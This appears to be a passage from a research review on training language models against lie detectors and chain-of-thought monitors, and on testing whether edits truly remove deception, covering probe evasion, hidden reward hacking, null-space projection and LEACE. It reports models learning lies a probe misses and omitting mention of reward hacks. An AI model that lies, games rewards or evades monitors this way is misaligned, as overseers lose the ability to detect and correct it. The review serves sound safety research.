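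The other proposal, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, is that developers train on the detector once, at the very end, and never train for capabilities afterwards, so that surviving misbehavior has no chance to develop further. They would also run their evaluations on the version from before this last step and trust the final version no more than that one. The advice about evaluation is sound because the detector's record applies to the earlier version, but the advice to train once at the end is doubtful. It treats training as a single step that removes misbehavior, when one round of training consists of many small updates, each of which can move the model closer to evasion.

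The industry has moved toward a soft version of the rule, and only for written reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Even this has proved difficult to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the signal that graded them, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

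Small leaks of this kind may not show up in overall measurements. OpenAI also accidentally graded some reasoning, in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of those episodes. The grader would then have penalized such mentions in only about 15 of every million training episodes. The model could still learn to omit them without otherwise changing its reasoning or its average monitorability score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

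## Training on a probe's score: honesty or evasion

Some models trained on probe scores became more truthful, while others lied in nine answers out of ten without setting off the detector. Part of the difference comes from how the score is used in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sorts earlier work into three groups, according to whether the score is a term in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), a reward, or a way to help decide which of two answers gets the label "better".

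### Three routes from a probe to a model

When the score is part of the loss, the training algorithm computes gradients through the probe. A gradient shows how much the loss would change if each number in a calculation changed slightly. The algorithm works backward from the score through the activations to the model's weights, so it computes which change in h would lower the score fastest. For a linear probe, that change is always directly opposite to w. In the toy model, where w = (1, −1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 2), subtracting 0.2w gives (2.8, 1.2, 2) and lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. After five such steps, h is (2, 2, 2) and the score is −1, the same result as projecting out w. Real training changes the weights, so h can move only as far as the weights allow. But each step is still chosen to lower the score, whether or not the answer improves.

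The Zurich and Tübingen researchers behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used this route. For each token, their loss includes

max(0, 1 + score)

along with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary instructions. The first term is zero for any score of −1 or lower, so it treats all activations on that side of the boundary alike. That is how models could satisfy the fixed probe and keep their harmful behavior. Replacing it with a set of 16 nonlinear probes made little difference as long as the researchers kept the set fixed. The probes that they kept updating did change the behavior, sometimes oddly. One version of Llama 3 8B, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

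A reward acts on the model differently. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The update from an answer y is proportional to

(R(y) − average R) × ∇ log p(y)

where R(y) is the reward and ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write y. The probe affects only R(y), which is a single number. Since w appears nowhere else, the algorithm never computes how the activations would have to change to lower the score.

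Suppose a model writes four answers, and the probe gives them probabilities of being deceptive of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus that probability, the average reward is 0.5, and subtracting it from each answer's reward gives pushes of −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If the last answer is a lie that the probe missed, training reinforces it more than any other. Training changes the weights to make some texts more likely than others, and the activations change as a by-product.

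Using the probe to label answers adds a step between the probe and the model. The probe helps decide which of two answers counts as better, and the model then learns from the resulting pairs. The honesty team rewarded answers with low probe scores.

If gradients don't flow through the probe, training doesn't directly push the model's activations toward a better score. But any probe misses some lies, and using its scores as rewards or labels can still train the model to tell more of those lies.

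### A lie detector that helps to label the data

Cundy and Gleave tested the label route by simulating a company that wants to save money on labeling. Its cheap labelers prefer deceptive answers unless something alerts them to the deception, while its expensive labelers recognize lies and prefer the truth. The company pays for a few expensive labels, trains a lie detector on them, and uses it to decide which of the remaining answers to send to the expensive labelers.

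Each example in DolusChat pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, meaning one that directly contradicts the background information in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples, about 3,250, to train a logistic probe, the kind used in the toy model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They also tried versions with 1 and 3 billion weights and found no clear trend with size.

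For the remaining examples, they assigned a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. A formula turned these rewards into simulated choices between the two answers:

P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]

Under these rewards, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time, although Cundy and Gleave put the second figure at about 5%. Any model that could evade the detector therefore still earned the most reward by lying.

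Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these choices in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the fixed pairs and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It is off-policy because the model being trained didn't write the answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A second model, trained to predict the labelers' preferences, provided the rewards for these answers. The detector was not used after the labeling.

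Three of the trained models, tested on the same 100 prompts, show the range of outcomes:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labeling | Answers that were lies | Detector scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Similar to those of honest answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, many well above honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Higher than those of honest answers |

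With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers rose abruptly to more than 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Suppose a model lies without knowing which lies the detector will miss. If the detector catches a share t of lies, lying receives an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, while the truth receives 1. Lying at random therefore gives a higher average reward than telling the truth only if t is below one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, the average reward for lying at random would be about 0.3, yet the model lied almost all the time. It must have learned to produce lies that the detector missed more often than average. The calculation is rough, because GRPO used predicted rewards, but the observed threshold of about 75% is far above one third.

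In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar shift in an experiment where honest answers improved with practice. They trained models on questions where one verdict earns a reward of b unchecked, even if it is a bluff. The honest verdict comes with evidence and earns r if a program accepts the evidence, which happens with probability p at the start. Honesty should earn more on average when pr is greater than b, and no run that started above this point ended in widespread bluffing. Some runs that started slightly below it also ended honest, because the models got better at supplying valid evidence. With pr at 95% of b, all four runs on a logic task first shifted toward bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed. In both experiments,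 training changed how often each kind of answer succeeded, so the initial rewards didn't settle the outcome.

Rewarding honesty more heavily can make models report bugs that don't exist. When pr was three times b, both code models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained called about half of all correct programs buggy.

DPO produced fewer than 25% deceptive answers at realistic detection rates, which is only partly reassuring. A model that just copied the labelers' preferences would lie in about 5% of its answers if the detector caught every lie and 73% if it caught none. At a true positive rate of 82%, linear interpolation gives 17%, close to the 15% in the table. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO gives a model little chance to learn which lies succeed, because it never gets feedback on its own answers. DPO seems to have limited the evasion by optimizing less effectively, and it usually teaches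 other skills less well than GRPO too. A model that lies in 15% of its answers also wouldn't support a claim that training removed the deception.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model also mattered. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO maximized the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities had moved from those of the reference, which was the original model fine-tuned on the preferred answers. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to around 90% undetected lies, while larger values brought deception down toward zero. β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 91% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the reward model was then trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

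Those two detectors were the same probe at different thresholds, with a false positive rate of 0.1% for the first and 1% for the second. A company that wants few false alarms therefore has a reason to choose the threshold at which its model is more likely to learn to evade the probe. Cundy and Gleave also found more deception when they used a more powerful reward model, which suggests that better training methods could require better detectors. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of successful evasion, and they doubt that strong drift penalties are practical for frontier models, since developers increasingly use small ones.

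The honesty team should be cautious about relying on the successful runs. Meta had already trained the Llama models to be honest, so a strong drift penalty kept them near a fairly truthful starting point. Cundy and Gleave mostly tested whether a model stays honest when undetected lies are rewarded. If the team instead wants to remove an existing habit of lying, the same penalty would keep the model close to that habit.

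The evidence for evasion is strong because the measure of honesty didn't involve the detector. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If it mislabeled honest and deceptive answers at the same rate, an entirely honest model would appear to lie in 9% of its answers. The 8% in the table may therefore reflect a model that hardly lied, but a 9% error rate can't explain the 93%.

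The detector scores in the table come from the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's answers. The low scores therefore reflect changes in the text of the answers rather than in the trained model's activations. Many of the lies still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labeling only if it catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data. They also recommend off-policy training, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and monitoring that played no part in the labeling.

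### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used probe scores directly as rewards and found no sign of evasion. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false factual claims (hallucinations). One probe marked individual claims in the model's text, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When a claim looked false, the system asked the model in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes then scored the retraction or correction. During training, all reward scores came from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. This frozen copy also judged whether each response was readable and on topic, and the final reward multiplied these ratings by the probe's score.

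After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

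Only 10 points of the 58% reduction come from a change in what the model does on its own. The other 48 depend on running the probes alongside the model and letting it revise its text, using the best of 32 attempts for each revision. Much of that benefit doesn't require training on the probes, since the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections. Describing the 58% as removal would therefore include the effect of a system that has to keep running.

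The 10 points also depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded both the training data and the final outputs. Using web search, it decided which claims were false in the data used to train the probes, and it graded the retractions and corrections from which the reward probes learned. It then graded the final outputs with the same prompts and tools. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it, training may encourage it, and the final evaluation will count it as true. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are largely consistent by construction. They audited many labels by hand and looked for errors in the pipeline, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

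This overlap is less serious than the honesty team's, because the final test graded the model's text and didn't use a probe reading as proof. Prasad and colleagues also checked whether hallucinations had fallen for less welcome reasons. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, but this test again used the same grader.

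The monitoring probes still worked on the trained model, but they missed many false claims. When the system inserted corrections into the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. Without inserted corrections, the figures were 88% and 61%. The second of the two probes did very well in validation (AUROC 0.94), where it read the base model's activations and received correctly marked claims. In use, it read the trained model's activations and relied on the first probe to mark the claims. The missed claims therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

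The reward probes, which training did optimize against, ranked attempted corrections about equally well on the trained model's activations and on the base model's. In a single run, Prasad and colleagues used each set of activations to pick the best of 32 attempts, and the share of successful corrections barely changed. This result supports using the probes to choose between answers. It doesn't show that an alarm threshold set before training would still work, because the ranking would stay the same even if every score dropped by the same amount.

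Prasad and colleagues conclude that the desired behavior was easier for their model to learn than evading the probe, and that more training might change this. The payoffs probably also favored the desired behavior. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a successful lie earned twice as much as the truth. A false correction that evaded Prasad and colleagues' probe earned no more than a true one with the same score, and the model could always retract a claim it wasn't sure of. The method is attractive because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

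### Training pressure on written reasoning

Rewards can lead a model to hide misbehavior even when no probe is involved, as OpenAI's coding experiments showed. Google measured a similar effect in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts, or reward hacks, that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

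Over the same period, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

Suppose the run started with 1,000 shortcuts and ended with 26% more. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The number that it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to about 801, which is far less than the vocabulary suggests. This is only an illustration, because the 26% refers to features of the solutions and not to a count of shortcuts.

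Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. Production models have come under similar pressure by accident. Redwood Research notes that one of Anthropic's technical errors, which also affected Claude Mythos, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

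Google could see the problem because it compared the reasoning with the solutions, which gave it evidence of shortcuts whether or not the model mentioned them. A developer who trains on a probe's score likewise needs evidence that doesn't depend on the probe.

### What a frozen reference model protects against

Cundy and Gleave and Prasad and colleagues both used a frozen reference model to read text that another model had written. The developer lets the edited model answer a prompt, then gives the prompt and the answer to an unchanged copy of the original, records the copy's activations and applies the probe to them. The two possible readings of an answer y are

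edited model: w·h_new(y) + b

frozen copy: w·h_old(y) + b

An edit can change the probe's score on the edited model by changing either the text or how the model represents it, but it can change the score on the unedited copy only by changing the text. If the same answer scores low on the edited model and high on the copy, the edit has changed the model's activations. If both scores are low, either the model has stopped lying or it now writes lies that the probe misses.

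A frozen copy also blocks the first route. The edited model passes words to the copy, and ordinary gradients don't flow through the discrete choice of a word. The probe's score can still influence which answers training reinforces, but it provides no gradient for adjusting the edited model's activations.

This protection is useful because activations can drift even when nobody trains on a probe, as Duan found after routine updates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning with an ordinary coding reward. The performance of a probe fitted to the base model and never updated fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the fixed probe's drop therefore came from using an old probe on a new model. A frozen copy avoids that part of the drop because its activations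 still match the probe.

Drift isn't inevitable, however. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a linear probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's activations after the model's verdicts had become dishonest. Their reward used no probe, so nothing in training favored answers with particular probe readings. Developers have to measure how far an old probe remains valid after each edit. One way is to compare its readings on the original and edited models, which requires keeping both models and running each answer through both.

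If a probe misses a lie in the original model's activations, it will also miss that lie when it reads a frozen copy of the model. Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model wrote many such lies, even though the probe read its activations from an unchanged model. A frozen copy also doesn't make a detector independent after training has used its scores. Reading the probe from a frozen copy throughout would have dealt with drift in the activations, but the honesty team would still have used the same labels and the same w to guide the edit, pick the final checkpoint and confirm the result.

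The probe's earlier error rates may not apply to text the model writes after an edit, since the edit can make the model write in a style that the probe's test data didn't include.

A frozen copy also has access only to the text and to what the original model had learned. This is enough in DolusChat, because the background information in the prompt contradicts every lie. It may not be enough if the edited model has since learned new facts and makes false statements about them, because the copy may process those statements much as it would true ones. A similar problem arises when the model uses a shortcut it never mentions and the reader sees only the written reasoning.

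The copy's activations are evidence about the text, not about the edited model's internals. If the honesty team claimed that the assistant no longer represents the difference between a lie and a true answer, readings from the copy couldn't support or refute that. Testing the claim would require examining the assistant's own activations with a probe trained after the edit.

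## Fitting a fresh probe after the edit

A fresh probe, trained on the edited model's own activations, can't be out of date, and the edit had no chance to optimize against its particular weights. It can still mislead in other ways, and most of the procedure exists to catch them:

1. Freeze the edited model. If the team changes the model after seeing a result, it starts again with new probes and new test data.
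2. Run labeled examples through both the edited and the unedited model, and record activations at every layer and at several positions in the text. Keep these examples separate from the edit's training material.
3. Train several kinds of probe at each layer, at least a linear one and a small neural network, from several random starting points.
4. Train the same probes in the same way on the unedited model.
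5. Train them again on random labels, as a control.
6. Choose the best layer and kind of probe on one set of examples, and report the score on another.

Running the same test on the unedited model checks whether the probes can detect deception at all. If they can't detect it in a model that lied often, their failure on the edited model isn't evidence that the edit worked.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) divided their data well when testing methods for removing sensitive attributes from the activations of image models. They fitted the removal method on one group of people, trained the new probes on a second and tested them on a third, with no person in more than one group. The honesty team would divide its material by scenario in the same way, because two questions about the same fault in the same app are hardly independent.

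Where a probe reads matters because a model can keep information at one position and lose it at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how well models represent a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probe performance changed little at the positions of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. A team that probed only the last position would have reported a loss of information that was still available earlier in the input.

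*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe after each layer and reports the highest test accuracy, so that information surviving at any layer shows up. This suits a search, but picking the highest of many scores inflates the result, as it does with checkpoints. Three kinds of probe at 32 layers give 96 scores. On 1,000 balanced test examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so if every probe were guessing and the errors were independent, the best would still score nearly 54%. Testing the chosen probe once on separate data removes this bias. The team can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and compare the two highest scores.

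### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a task a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could get them right only by memorizing which word had which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

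| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same network did almost as well on tags that Hewitt and Liang had made up. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

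Flipping a coin to label each answer would be a useless control for the honesty team, because no probe can predict coin flips for answers it has never seen. The probe would always score about 50% on the control. Hewitt and Liang's control worked because the same words recurred in the test data. The team should therefore assign random labels to whatever recurs in its own data, such as the company or the question template. If a probe scores 80% on the real labels and 78% on labels assigned at random to each company, it is mostly recognizing companies.

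A control can also preserve a known clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations to predict whether the model will succeed at a task. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in their main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. If deceptive answers in the honesty team's material are shorter than honest ones, the team could shuffle labels among answers of similar length to see whether its probe detects anything besides length.

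Linguists who use probes disagree about how much control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random tag never changes, so the control is an unnaturally simple task that rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. An edit that made inputs harder to tell apart would therefore lower control accuracy and raise selectivity, even if the probe's accuracy on the real labels stayed the same. The team should report both accuracies as well as the difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone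 who already has the activations, which also reflects how hard the labels were to learn.

### A held-out score that missed the leak

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the probe has to come after the edit. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emoji. An encoder turned the tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicted the sentiment from them. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same numbers. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on location and wording.) Training improved the adversary's predictions and at the same time changed the encoder to make them worse. In symbols, the encoder minimized

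L(sentiment) − L(adversary)

where each L is the classifier's error. Half the tweets carried each race label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right on 49.0% of the development tweets, and the encoder seemed to have lost all information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets, but it was right 56.0% of the time. With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so luck cannot explain the difference.

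The reassuring 49.0% was already a held-out score, because neither the encoder nor the adversary had trained on the development tweets. Holding out data protects against memorization, but memorization wasn't the problem. New classifiers also beat chance on the tweets the encoder had trained on. A more likely explanation is that the encoder kept changing in response to the adversary, so the adversary, unlike the new classifier, never had time to fit a fixed target.

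Even 56.0% understated the leak, since the encoder had learned to hide race on the very tweets from which the new classifier learned. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, accuracy rose to 59.7%. The results also varied between tasks. In the mention task, the network predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarially trained encoder |
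|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored around 50% in all four cases, although training had removed 59% of the above-chance accuracy in the first case but only 16% in the third. Its score therefore didn't show whether an edit was fairly effective or did very little.

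Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. With two adversaries, a new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task rose to 57.4%. With five it fell to 54.8%, and with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. The probes that the Zurich and Tübingen researchers kept updating are also adversaries in this sense, so their scores during training could not have replaced the scores of the fresh probes that the researchers fitted at the end.

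The attribute can also be easy to read on some inputs even when average accuracy is 56%. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times with a new classifier each time. At least nine of the ten classifiers agreed on 946 of the development tweets, and they were right about 776 of those (82%). Coin flips would have produced about 215 such agreements, half of them correct. A developer who reports an accuracy close to chance should therefore check whether the correct answers cluster on certain inputs.

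Kumar and colleagues object to calling Elazar and Goldberg's result a failure of removal, because a network may carry information about race without using it. Their objection is fair for any claim about the sentiment predictions, but the test still shows that the information was not gone.

### Removing whatever a linear probe finds

If one probe isn't enough, a developer can keep fitting new ones and removing what they find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative null-space projection:

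1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the unwanted property.
2. Project w out of every activation, by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w.
3. Train a new linear probe on the results and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new linear probe does no better than guessing.

The repetition is necessary because many directions can each encode part of the property. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They labeled words as male or female by their position along the line from "he" to "she", so a linear classifier could initially separate the two groups perfectly. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered accuracy only to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%.

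After 35 rounds, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of removal because the method works by making linear classifiers fail. A small neural network recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy, while a kernel classifier, which is also nonlinear, did no better than guessing. A team that had tried only the kernel classifier would have wrongly concluded that the nonlinear information about gender was gone too.

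Projection also goes wrong when the probe's direction isn't the direction of the concept, which, by Kumar and colleagues' proof, can happen even if the concept alone predicts the labels perfectly. Suppose each activation has two entries, g for gender and m for profession, and that the data contain four kinds of people:

| Gender label | g | m |
|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 0.5 |
| − | −1 | −0.5 |
| + | 3 | −0.5 |
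| − | −3 | 0.5 |

The sign of g always gives the right label, but the width of the gap between the classes depends on the closest points, here the first two. A probe that uses only g leaves a distance of 1 on each side, while weights of (1, 0.5) increase it to about 1.12. A probe trained for the widest gap therefore uses profession, even though profession points the wrong way for the other two groups.

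Projecting out (1, 0.5) turns (g, m) into

(0.2g − 0.4m, 0.8m − 0.4g)

Before the edit, a classifier that predicted profession from the second entry did not depend on gender. That entry is now 0.8m − 0.4g, so the classifier does depend on gender. For someone with m = 0.5 and g = 3, the entry changes from 0.5 to −0.8, which reverses the classifier's prediction. The first two groups both land on (0, 0), so their professions can no longer be distinguished. The other two groups still differ, so a second round finds a direction to remove. After that, every activation is zero and contains no information about gender or profession.

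Kumar and colleagues saw both kinds of damage in experiments. They started with clean classifiers, trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A sound removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. In one task, the classifier detected number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, however strongly length and number words were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because when length and number words agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier already relied more on length when its accuracy started to fall than it had before the edit.

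On a large set of sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of negation words, projection reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation except zero. These experiments kept the main classifier fixed, while Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer after projection, which may recover some of the lost accuracy. Adversarial training also failed the test with a clean classifier, which began to use the concept that the training was supposed to remove.

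The honesty team could check a removal method by running it on a model that was never dishonest, which takes little effort. If the method changes that model's answers, part of what it removes is something other than dishonesty.

### What equal averages guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula, also called LEACE. The paper proves that when every class has the same average activation, and only then, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss (one whose curve bends upward), such as the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train probes.

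A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the probe gives them the same average score, whatever its weights. Varying the scores around that average can only increase a convex loss, so the probe minimizes the loss by giving every activation the same score.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

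r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, the formula removes one direction. In a test on part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

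A four-point example shows what the guarantee doesn't cover. Class A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same pattern as the two-coordinate example without the noise. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing.

A linear probe gives each point the score w₁x + w₂y + b, with high scores meaning A. The two A points score b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), so any change in the weights that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. Starting from equal scores, such a change increases the cross-entropy loss on one point more than it reduces the loss on the other. The same holds for class B, so the best choice is w₁ = w₂ = b = 0. This probe guesses 50% for every point, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.693 per point. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, the loss is 0.910. Yet the product xy is 1 for every A and −1 for every B, so a probe that multiplies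 the coordinates is always right.

Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. The linear rule "A if x + y is greater than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly. A probe trained on cross-entropy wouldn't find this rule, but someone could set the boundary by hand.

He and colleagues measured how much these limits matter in practice. They used LEACE to remove attributes from photographs of celebrities, with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, and then checked the result in three ways:

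| Probe | Data for the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 in every case |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first result is mathematically guaranteed for any photographs and any attribute, so it is no evidence about what remains after the edit. This check is circular even though the probe is new, because LEACE had already equalized the averages on that data.

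A probe can also miss information that is readable only within groups. He and colleagues studied a hospital that wants to share the activations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the activations could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall AUROC makes this leak easy to miss, because it was 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. The researchers prove that when tubes and the diagnosis are associated, no edit can equalize the average activations of patients with and without a tube both overall and within each diagnosis unless it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis.

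A classifier trained after an edit can use information that remains within groups of examples. *LEACE* includes a test on short biographies, in which a classifier's ability to recognize people's professions differed between men and women by 0.198 on average. The edit reduced this gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. The honesty team should therefore fit probes separately for each topic or kind of question, as well as on the whole set.

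### Two ways to misread the result

A fresh probe may fail because it is too weak, as the linear classifiers above did. The team can reduce this risk by using more examples, more flexible probes and more layers, and by checking how easily the same probes succeed on the unedited model. If a probe succeeds with 500 examples on the unedited model but performs at chance with 50,000 on the edited one, the edit has at least made the information much harder to extract. But a reviewer can always suggest another kind of probe, including one that generates text from the activations. *LEACE* notes that in the worst case activations could hold information in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. A failed probe therefore supports a claim only about the probes the team tried, which the report should list.

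The opposite error is to treat a successful probe as proof that the behavior remains. A model that rightly refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent has to recognize that the request is harmful, and a fresh probe can detect that recognition. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes still worked after harmful answers had become rare. The paper counts this as a benefit because developers can keep monitoring the model. It also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

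A probe can also succeed because of correlation. As Kumar and colleagues point out, if the unwanted concept agrees with the main task's label in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the concept 80% of the time from a model that represents only the task. A better baseline than chance is a model that never had the unwanted property, if one exists. For each comparison, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten such models without the data that the edited model was supposed to forget, and measured how much the ten differed from each other. They treat a result outside that range as a sign of incomplete forgetting, but do not accept a result inside it as proof of complete forgetting.

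When a probe still succeeds after an edit, it sometimes reveals a real problem. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an edit that stopped a model from reproducing a secret, although a probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model. After a single step of training on the secret, the model could reproduce it again. The honesty team should therefore test the model's answers more thoroughly when a probe succeeds.

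### Labels for a behavior that no longer appears

Elazar and Goldberg could label their tweets without looking at the network, because an author's race doesn't depend on what an encoder does. Deception is harder to label, because to train a fresh probe in the ordinary way, the honesty team needs examples of the edited model lying. If it can collect thousands of them, the claim that the edit removed deception is already false. Otherwise, it has to get its labels from another source, and each alternative changes what the probe measures.

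The team can run fixed texts through the edited model, using honest and deceptive answers written by people or by the unedited model. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers did much the same with harmful and harmless answers. This gives the team as many examples of both classes as it needs, but the activations come from a model processing a lie it didn't write. A probe may detect that the text contradicts the background information, which an honest model's activations should reflect too.

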